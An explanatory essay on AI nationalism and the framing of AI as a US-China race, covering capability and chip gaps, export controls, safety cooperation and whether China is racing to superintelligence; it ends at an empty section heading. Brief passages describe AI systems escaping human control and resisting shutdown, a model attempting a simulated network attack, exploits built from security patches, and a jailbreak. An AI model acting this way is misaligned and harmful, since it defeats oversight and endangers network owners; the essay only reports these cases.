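# AI nationalism and the idea that AI is a clash between East and West

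## Background: two AI powers and a shared safety problem

AI nationalism is the view that a nation should control or lead artificial intelligence for the sake of its own power, security or identity. It centers on the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems. Politicians, executives and journalists often describe AI development as a race between the two, and some call it a clash between East and West. President Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". American AI executives also want the United States to keep its lead, but they say that avoiding the worst outcomes depends on some cooperation with China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

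### Models, chips and adoption in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Most American frontier models are proprietary, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers (up to trillions of them) that the model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it and build on it, according to *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Customers like such models because they are cheap and give users control. But the developer can never take the model back, and a determined user can remove its safeguards.

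In December 2026 the strongest models on public sale are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a proprietary model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index built to compare models over time. On December 3 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they keep private, so the true gap could be wider.

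Other estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to nine months. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). A month later, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4, the best Chinese model it had seen, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), estimates six to nine months.

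Part of this disagreement is about whether to measure the gap in percent or in months. Frontier scores climb fast, and a gap of a few percent can represent several months of progress. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Describing that gap as 8% gives a rather different impression from describing it as three months. China Daily, a state newspaper, used a percentage in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), putting the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record".

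The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. Most of this evidence fits a lead of three to nine months. But the lead belongs more to a handful of companies than to a country. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American frontier companies against dozens of strong Chinese ones.

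The American lead in chips is much larger. AI developers measure their resources in compute, the processing power available for training and running models. The American company Nvidia designs the most advanced AI chips, and its main Chinese competitor is Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 6 million, and that Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. By these estimates, the total computing power of Huawei's output is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of rooftop cooling units to estimate that one of the largest AI data centers in China has about 7% of the compute of the largest American one, with wide error bars. The compute gap between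 the two countries as a whole is smaller, probably because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much compute as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that it has nine times as much.

Which country leads in AI depends on what is measured, and China is ahead in some aspects of adoption. Chinese companies want their cheap open models to be widely used, and some of their customers are American. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the think tank Institute for Economics and Peace, 67% of industrial firms in China use AI in production, compared with 34% in the United States. China also leads in research publications and robots, while the United States leads in private investment, according to the summary of the Stanford survey in Caixin Global (2026).

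### Export controls

Export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad, explain much of the gap in chips. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. To sell such a chip to a Chinese customer, a company needs a license from the US Commerce Department, which can refuse it. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reports that US-led restrictions also cover the machines that make the chips.

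The limits on machines have a deeper effect because they hold back China's own production. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on a chip. Without the best ones, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei's flagship chip for 2026 has half the performance of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, up to 8,192 in one planned system, but chips far apart in such a large system exchange data more slowly. Somala and Bye expect no Chinese replacement for the machines until after 2030.

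The controls leak. Smuggling networks have brought restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and a Chinese company could also rent computing time on American chips in a third country. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), moved to close the rental route. Under its new rule a data center that uses advanced American chips needs a license to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters now also need one to send such chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. (The bureau wrote of "super intelligence" chips. The Trump administration now uses that term for AI in general, though most writers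 mean by it an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields.)

It is harder to say how much all this slows Chinese models. China has about an eighth of America's compute, yet its models trail by only a few months, a smaller gap than one might expect. Anthropic has offered part of an explanation. It accuses Moonshot and other Chinese companies of "distillation", meaning that they trained their own models on millions of exchanges with American ones. The US government has made a similar accusation. China has replied that the United States is trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", ABC News reported. Some analysts think the chip controls will backfire by pushing Chinese firms to invent ways around them.

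### China's 2017 plan

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its targets were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to have some world-leading AI technology by 2025, and to be the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The 2030 target included a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, about 150 billion dollars at the time.

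China's 2017 AI plan drew Washington's attention because it set a year by which a rival government aimed to be first in the field. Industrial plans with round-number targets are common in China, and much of this one dealt with factories, hospitals and schools. But the State Council also wanted companies, universities and the armed forces to share their advances, so American defense officials could read an economic plan as a military one. In 2018 Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Vision of Humanity traces the spread of the phrase "AI Cold War" among policymakers to the 2017 plan, and says people still debate whether such talk described a competition or helped to create it.

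### Dangers that cross borders

Many harms from AI stay within one country, where its own laws can deal with them, but criminal misuse often crosses borders. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, when directed to attack a simulated company network, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished all of them in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, weakly protected systems. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and once the weights are public, a criminal in any country can use them against victims in any other. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model,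 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes.

An AI agent, a system that acts on its own over a network, can accidentally damage a computer abroad as easily as one nearby. A flaw in a widely used model appears wherever people use the model.

The gravest case would be loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and nobody can correct them or shut them down. The evidence here is thinner, and researchers disagree about how likely this is. Most accept that if it happened, the developer's nationality would protect no one, and a country that took every precaution at home would still depend on the precautions of others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued along these lines in a September 2026 essay. He called for a slowdown in AI development and continued chip controls on China, and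 also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

Safety cooperation, meaning joint work by rival states on such dangers, ranges from limited to extensive, and each further level requires governments to reveal or give up more.

1. Talks. Officials or scientists meet and compare worries. This is cheap. Samm Sacks, of Johns Hopkins University, told ABC News that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had no need of a formal agreement and could simply acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.
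2. Incident warnings. A government tells others when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, harm that could spread. States have had a treaty of this kind for nuclear accidents since 1986, the year of Chernobyl. The price is embarrassment, and some disclosure of what one's systems can do.
3. Shared testing. Experts examine models together or agree on common tests. The British and American work on Kimi K3 is an example between allies. Rivals would find it harder, because a good test of how a model attacks networks also teaches the testers something about attacking networks.
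4. Binding limits. Governments accept rules on what anyone may build or release, for instance a ceiling on the compute that goes into training one model, along with some means of checking. A state that keeps such a rule while its rival cheats may end up worse off than with no rule at all.

Rivalry could rule out the higher steps of cooperation while leaving the lower ones possible, so when someone calls cooperation possible or hopeless, it matters which step they mean. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at their summits in 2026, but a meeting by itself is only the lowest step.

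### What a frame is

A frame is a way of describing an issue that highlights some causes, interests and remedies and hides others. For example, people framed the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 in several ways within days.

Parts of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* present K3 as a scientific advance, describing its 2.8 trillion parameters, built-in vision and design for long programming tasks. Readers of that account want to know how the model works and whether others can build on it. The release was also a commercial threat to American companies. Axios pointed out that K3 ranked above Anthropic's recent flagship, Opus 4.8, in one comparison while costing 40% less, which put pressure on those companies to lower their prices and justify their vast data centers. Their obvious remedy is a better or cheaper product.

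However, Axios opened the same article by reporting that America's "commanding lead" was gone. A day later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) placed K3 in a "global competition for supremacy", with stakes perhaps the highest since the nuclear bomb. This framing makes the release an enemy's victory over America, or close to one, and the remedies that come to mind are restrictions on Chinese models and lighter safety rules for American ones.

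All of these descriptions can be true. Each frame includes some facts and omits others, so judging it requires checking what it leaves out as well as whether its facts are correct. The claim of a lost lead relied on rankings for coding and text. Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI had found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, which a security official might care about more. The testers also used a frame, since they treated the model as a hazard to measure.

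Two frames dominate talk about AI in the United States and China. In the race frame, AI development is a contest that one country wins and the others lose, though people dispute whether such a race exists. In the civilization frame, the contest is between cultures with incompatible values, usually "the West" and China. Are these frames accurate, where do they come from, and do they reduce cooperation on the dangers both countries face?

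## What AI nationalism is

### Hogarth's forecast

The term comes from Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. Hogarth, a British investor who later chaired the UK government's AI safety taskforce, predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would unsettle relations between states in three ways. It would create vast new businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested best might end up the richest. It would make new weapons and cyberattacks possible, so an early investor might gain military supremacy. More general AI would eventually speed up science, and Hogarth suspected this would matter most, because the leading country might then be first to other inventions, such as a working fusion reactor. He expected governments to take charge of AI once they saw what was at stake, as they had with nuclear technology and oil.

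Hogarth listed nine things a state could do, roughly from the most common to the least. It could fund research, set standards that suited its own companies, subsidize venture capital, invest directly in companies or become their main customer. It could also block foreign takeovers, foreign investment and foreign partnerships, or nationalize a company. He expected states to use the measures near the end of the list much more. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have stopped the sale, or should even reverse it.

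He did not welcome most of this. He quoted George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power, and called nationalism "a dangerous path". In the long run he wanted AI to be a global public good under a non-profit world organization. In the meantime he thought some "AI patriotism" would help smaller countries be heard.

Eight years later, Hogarth's general forecast looks good, but several of his specific ones don't. Governments now treat AI as a strategic asset. In 2025 the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts among its investments in AI. It also restricts the flow of chips, capital and personal data to China. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025), the trade scholar Susan Aaronson could think of no other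 case in which one country had denied another so many of the inputs to a product. Hogarth expected governments to stop foreigners from buying, but his nine actions did not include export controls, which stop Americans from selling and have been the most important measures so far.

Hogarth was wrong to predict that Washington would leave Google and Amazon alone because it cared more about competing with China. In August 2024 the Justice Department won an antitrust case against Google over its search monopoly, though Aaronson reports that American officials did fear such cases would weaken their companies against Chinese ones. Britain never took DeepMind back. Hogarth also thought that government money could multiply investment in AI by 10 to 100, but US federal spending on AI research grew only from about $1.2 billion in 2016 to an estimated $3.1 billion in 2024, and private companies have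 paid for most of the boom. His prediction that laboratories would publish less, to keep dangerous research from criminals and terrorists, is half right. It fits the leading American companies better than the Chinese ones, which release open-weight models.

### One nationalism or several

Hogarth wrote mainly about the United States, China and Britain. *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, also covers the European Union, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. In the introduction, the institute calls the two-country picture "myopic". India, for instance, aims in its national strategy to become an "AI garage" for 40% of the world, developing products at home and selling them to other developing countries. The Emirates want a secure position after oil. South Africa wants other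 countries to see it as Africa's leader in AI, though its government has not said how it would measure that.

The plural is useful because these governments want different things. But the collection covers nearly every way a state can shape its AI industry, from tax credits to antitrust law, so the term is too broad to distinguish much.

Other writers use the term more narrowly. Aaronson's *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) reserves it for policies that hamper foreign AI, whether or not officials intend that effect. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of six US Senate hearings, uses it for a belief that ties American companies to national values. Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, stresses identity and traces talk of an AI arms race to old ideas of racial and civilizational superiority.

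### A definition in three parts

These uses fit together if AI nationalism has three parts that can occur separately:

1. A belief about control. The nation, through its government or its own companies, should control or lead AI, and should not leave this to foreigners or to an international body.
2. A policy of national advantage. The government tries to improve the nation's position in AI relative to other nations, by building up its own industry or by holding others back.
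3. An appeal to national identity. Advocates justify the belief or the policy by who the nation is: its history, culture, values or rightful rank.

The belief is essential to AI nationalism, while the appeal to identity is optional. A private citizen can hold the belief, and a government's policy is AI nationalism only if it follows from that belief.

One test for AI nationalism is whether a government would be content if a reliable foreign company supplied the same AI at the same price. If it would, it cares about the service and not about who controls it. It also matters whether a government wants to control the AI it depends on or to lead the world in AI. Only one nation can lead, but every nation could in principle have that control, so a government that wants control can accept a rival that has it too.

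Governments often adopt ordinary industrial policy without holding this belief. In 2024 the US government began a pilot program to give researchers computing power, data and models for AI research. Aaronson notes that foreign researchers at American institutions will probably be able to use it, and that it was not designed to distort trade. Tanner and colleagues class a measure as industrial strategy if it builds capacity at home while keeping the market open, and as protectionism if it discriminates against foreign suppliers. That is a good test of a policy, but it can miss the motive, since a government can keep its market open and still be determined to lead.

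AI nationalism is a branch of techno-nationalism, which is the same attitude applied to technology in general. Appeals to identity are easier to make about AI than about most other technologies, such as machine tools, because a chatbot answers questions about history and religion, and its answers partly reflect the choices of the people who trained it.

Digital sovereignty is a nation's control over its information systems in general. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes it from data sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, and from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where computers store data and who can access it. A state can assert much of this control by law alone, as the EU does with data protection rules that bind American companies without replacing them with European ones.

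"Sovereign AI" is the hardest term to separate from AI nationalism. It means a country's ability to govern important AI systems under its own laws, with enough independence in data, computing power, models and safety controls to do so in practice. Countries can have this ability to different degrees, and its parts depend on each other. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that a country that lags in data or computing power will struggle to control its models. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* attributes the term to Nvidia, which sells the chips that sovereign data centers need and gains customers when more governments want such centers.

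Sovereign AI is an ability, while AI nationalism is a view about who should have such abilities, along with the policies that follow. Aaronson rejects this distinction and prefers "AI nationalism" for both, because policies for sovereign AI also put the nation first. Many programs do, but a country may want only enough control to keep its hospitals running during a trade dispute, and may share the cost with its allies. Calling this nationalism hides the difference between protecting against the loss of a supplier and trying to beat a rival.

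### Five hard cases

| Case | Belief about control | Policy of advantage | Appeal to identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: AI should reflect its civilizational values | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| China: AI with "Chinese characteristics" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: gigafactories | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| A Gulf state that buys American chips | Weak | Yes | Varies |
| A US open-weight model to counter China | Yes, in the lead more than in control | Yes | Depends on the promotion |

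India's government clearly appeals to national identity. It argues that AI must reflect the country's civilizational values and treats digital sovereignty as non-negotiable, according to *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future*, an opinion article in E-International Relations. It also pays for the digitization of ancient manuscripts and for AI tools in Indian languages. Its efforts to gain an advantage in AI are more modest. India runs a public computing facility so that start-ups need not rely on Amazon or Microsoft, but its capacity is tiny compared with theirs, and much of the program is ordinary development policy. India also accepts substantial foreign help. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers there, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026).

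China has all three parts. Its companies receive state support, its government presses for self-reliance in chips, and foreign companies struggle to release models there. E-International Relations interprets the 2017 plan as a demand that AI have "Chinese characteristics" and strengthen the Communist Party's control, and adds that algorithms must embody "socialist core values". China's AI nationalism draws on two identities, one based on Chinese civilization and the other on the Party. Xi Jinping speaks of five thousand years of continuous civilization, and Chinese researchers train models on classical texts, but the socialist core values are those of a party that has governed since 1949. Abroad, though, the government talks of a shared future for mankind.

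The EU's gigafactories are large computing centers for training AI models. The plan in 2025 was to spend €20 billion on sites with about 100,000 AI chips each. The EU has both the belief and the policy of AI nationalism. In 2020 the commissioner Thierry Breton said that European companies should come first in the use of European data, and the Commission wants Europe to compete at the frontier of AI. Identity matters less, and "nationalism" is an awkward word for a union of 27 nations. Tanner and colleagues rank EU members among the leaders in every layer of AI technology except computing hardware, so the gigafactories will probably run on American chips, which would leave the EU's control incomplete.

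It is unclear whether a Gulf state that buys American chips is practicing AI nationalism. Saudi Arabia announced in 2024 that it would put $40 billion into AI developers at home and abroad, and Aaronson describes the Saudis and Emiratis as trying to buy their way into the top tier. Such a policy seeks national advantage, but a buyer whose next shipment depends on American export policy has accepted that another country controls its supply. The purchase is AI nationalism if it is a step toward independence, and closer to investment if the state mainly wants income after oil. Projects also differ in their connection to national identity. The Emirates' language model Jais serves Arabic speakers, while a rented data center serves any paying customer.

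The American open-weight model is an odd case because its developer gives control away, even to Chinese companies. Its promoters want the world to build on American technology, so their belief is about leadership, and the policy is to win users who might otherwise choose a Chinese model. Meta came close to this in November 2024, when it offered its open Llama models to the US government for national security work. Promoters appeal to identity if they say the model carries American values, but not if they only say it is cheap and good.

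### The case for it, and the objections

The strongest reason for AI nationalism is dependence on foreign suppliers. On June 12, 2026, the US government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all users (AsiaOne, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026) and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). Europeans began to speak of an American "kill switch", and the EU and Britain introduced many measures to support sovereign technology. *Kill switch and catch-up* (Adshead, 2026) contrasts these measures with a $2 trillion revenue gap.

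Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the fears are overblown. The shutoff was brief, and officials were reacting hastily, with the only tool they had, to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without shutting down its own most profitable companies. Reiners is probably right about the motive, but this isn't very reassuring, because a customer who can lose a supplier by accident still needs a second one. Reiners also reports that the EU's most senior digital official asked Washington for guaranteed access to American chips and models and didn't get it.

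The second supplier does not have to be a national one, though. Tanner and colleagues argue that almost no country could build every layer of AI itself, from minerals to chips to models. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out what it depends on at each layer, spreads its purchases and insists on common standards so that it can switch suppliers. Chinese open-weight models already offer Europeans an alternative, and nobody else can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own machines. Fear of dependence can even lead away from nationalism. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about a Europe without frontier models, uses that fear to argue for concessions to American companies. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects that this logic would have Europe accept almost any terms for access.

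Supporters also appeal to democracy. A few foreign companies make decisions about AI that affect people who never elected them and cannot remove them, and national control could give voters influence over those decisions again. The strength of this argument depends on the government making it. Tanner and colleagues warn that an authoritarian state can use the same language to justify censorship and surveillance. Even in a democracy, a law that binds foreign suppliers may achieve as much as a national model, if the suppliers choose to comply rather than leave.

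The argument from language is more concrete. Models trained mostly on English text can work poorly in other languages and reflect foreign assumptions. Singapore built its SEA-LION models partly to avoid a "West Coast American bias", and Taiwan built TAIDE partly as a counterweight to Chinese models. Jais is a model for the 400 million speakers of Arabic. Yet Indian companies already use a Hindi model made by Nvidia, so a country does not need to control a model for it to work well in the country's language. But a foreign company cannot promise to keep supporting a small language once it becomes unprofitable, or to let the speakers decide what the model should treat as offensive or true.

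Critics object first that countries would duplicate each other's work. If dozens of governments each build a data center and a language model, many will end up with expensive equipment that few people use and models worse than those they could have bought. Defenders can answer that backup capacity is supposed to sit idle most of the time. That argument justifies a modest reserve of computing power, or one that several countries share, but it hardly justifies a country trying to build the most advanced models itself.

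A government that depends on one or two national champions may also start to serve them. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for the most general models, reportedly at the urging of the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. The three governments argued that such rules would make Europe less competitive. In February 2024 Microsoft took a minority stake in Mistral, so the European champion was partly American-owned. Governments can attach conditions to their support and enforce competition law against their own companies, as the Google case shows, but this is harder when officials have told the public that the nation's future depends on those companies.

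The last objection is that AI nationalism makes research and trade less open. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, worries that models trained on separate national data will give conflicting results and deepen mistrust. Aaronson cites a World Bank study which found that US export controls reduced innovation in both the United States and China, although she finds the wider evidence on foreign competition and innovation mixed. China has the most complete AI nationalism of the five cases, yet its companies publish the strongest open-weight models in the world. They have commercial reasons to do so, and the government gains influence when foreigners build on Chinese technology. A nationalist government may therefore let companies share finished models quite openly while it restricts data, chips and foreign competitors.

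## The claim that AI is a race between the United States and China

Washington sees China as its rival in AI, and both parties describe the rivalry in similar words. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". A House Republican has called it an "arms race", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and others speak of a new cold war. People often use "race", "arms race" and "cold war" interchangeably, although the terms imply different things about the world.

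### Four descriptions

In an economic competition, companies in both countries try to sell more and better products. In a technology race, contestants try to reach the same technical goal first. In an arms race, two states build up weapons because each fears the other's. A cold war is a long, hostile contest between two blocs over arms, trade, ideology and influence in other countries, in which the main rivals avoid fighting each other directly.

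Whether each description fits depends partly on whether the payoff is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other side's loss.

| | Contestants | Finish line | Lasting prize | Zero-sum payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic competition | Companies that share a market | None | Not needed | Only for market share |
| Technology race | Rivals who all want the same goal | Yes, and everyone can recognize it | Yes, for whoever is first | Only for the prize of being first |
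| Arms race | Two states that fear each other | None | Not needed | For relative strength, but both can lose |
| New cold war | Two blocs | None that anyone can name in advance | The survival of one system | Each bloc treats most gains that way |

The race to the moon met the conditions for a technology race because two governments wanted the same thing and the whole world could see who got there first. The prize was prestige, and the Soviet Union was no poorer for coming second. An arms race is different because both sides can end up poorer or at war, so rivals sometimes agree to limit one. The race frame requires more than most of these descriptions, since it needs a finish line, a lasting prize and a loser who loses what the winner gains.

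### The argument that America must win

Two official documents set out the case. Congress's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made it in its *Final Report* (2021). The Trump administration made it again in July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the title "Winning the Race". The argument has four premises:

1. AI decides national power. The Commission's chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Robert Work, feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts (Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*). The White House expected the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.
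2. A lead can last. In the plan's opening quotation President Trump calls for the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".
3. China seeks the same prize. Schmidt and Work took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade.
4. Restraint therefore hands China victory. The White House wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that American companies can innovate faster than their competitors.

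The Commission did not accept the fourth premise in this form. It wanted a stronger government role, including $40 billion for AI research and a new technology council under the vice president. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, it also recommended a regular high-level dialogue with China on new technologies and warned that cutting all research ties would be harmful. The Commission wrote that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race", while the White House wrote that America must win "just like we won the space race".

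The 2025 plan also includes some precautions, which it evidently treats as compatible with winning. It calls for research on how AI systems work inside and how to control them, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

In a stronger version of the argument, the race is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. As Graylin describes this version in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, so the United States should move as fast as it can and deny China as much as it can. In 2024 another congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* noted in January 2025 that the recommendation had not yet changed American policy much, and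 that most politicians still wanted a general technological lead.

### AI and national power

The first premise has the best support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A country that led during such a period would gain a great deal. Skeptics reply that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production, which would slow the gains but not remove them.

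But a country gets power from using a technology as well as from inventing it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If that is right, the country with the best model could still gain less than the one whose factories, hospitals and army use good models widely. Chinese industrial firms are already about twice as likely as American ones to use AI in production. The premise is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether a government should spend its money on developing frontier models or on adoption.

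### How long a lead lasts

History gives little support to the second premise. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just four years. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Bill Drexel, a Hudson Institute analyst who wants America to extend its AI lead, concedes that its nuclear advantage "proved very shortlived". According to a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories are likely to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence. That is a reasonable guess because Chinese models are only months behind, though the American lead in chips should last longer.

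An "intelligence explosion" could make a small lead grow instead of shrink. AI systems already do much of the engineering at AI companies. If they became good enough to design their own successors, each generation could produce the next one faster. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade. At that rate, a country with a six-month lead would be ahead by what used to be five years of progress.

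Even then, the leader would have to stop its rival from stealing or copying the technology, and turn better AI into factories and weapons before the rival caught up. It would also face the rival's nuclear arsenal. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, though other analysts worry that AI could find hidden submarines or build a missile defense that stops every warhead. A lasting advantage is possible, but it would require faster progress than anyone has yet seen.

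Having more customers is another kind of lasting advantage. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Companies that have built their products around one supplier's chips and software are slow to switch, though open-weight models make switching easier. This advantage does not require superintelligence, but it is also what firms seek in ordinary economic competition.

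American officials who agree that there is a race disagree about what counts as winning it. Members of the Biden administration feared that China might reach AGI first, and restricted its access to chips to prevent that. Sacks preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips, and the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. A sale that helps China by the Biden administration's standard can therefore count as an American gain by Sacks's.

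### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, makes the best-known case against the third premise. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." He argues that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain from it, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He also fears that the story could become self-fulfilling.

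The Chinese government openly aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it competes hard in chips, models and robots. People disagree about whether it is also trying to build AGI or superintelligence before the United States does.

Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the main plan for spreading AI through the economy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" toward it. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. Even the 2017 plan that alarmed Washington looks fairly modest financially. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*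 puts the plan's 2030 target for the AI industry at about $190 billion in today's dollars, between market forecasts of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States.

Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. American companies mostly try to reach it by training ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. An expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that AGI interests some people in China but does not drive Party policy (Kulacki, 2025, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*).

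Most of the evidence on the other side is about companies. The same expert said that China's big AI firms are pursuing AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said so themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson described "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

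It is hard to tell from spending whether China wants to race to build AGI. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This might mean that Chinese firms want AGI less than American firms do, or that they can't buy enough chips to spend more. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer chips and less capital, it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale.

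The government's handling of computing power is better evidence. If Beijing were short of chips and determined to reach superintelligence first, it would have a strong reason to pool them. Transformer found no concerted attempt to do so. A secret program could have escaped notice, though probably not a very large one, because satellites can photograph big data centers.

Much of the case that China isn't racing comes from a small circle of writers; one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors also wrote the Transformer article. Beijing's intentions may also matter less than they seem to, because Chinese companies are close enough to the American frontier that China could approach superintelligence without any state plan to build it. Still, the public record up to October 2026 supports the conclusion of Rendall and colleagues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

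### Restraint and the three risks

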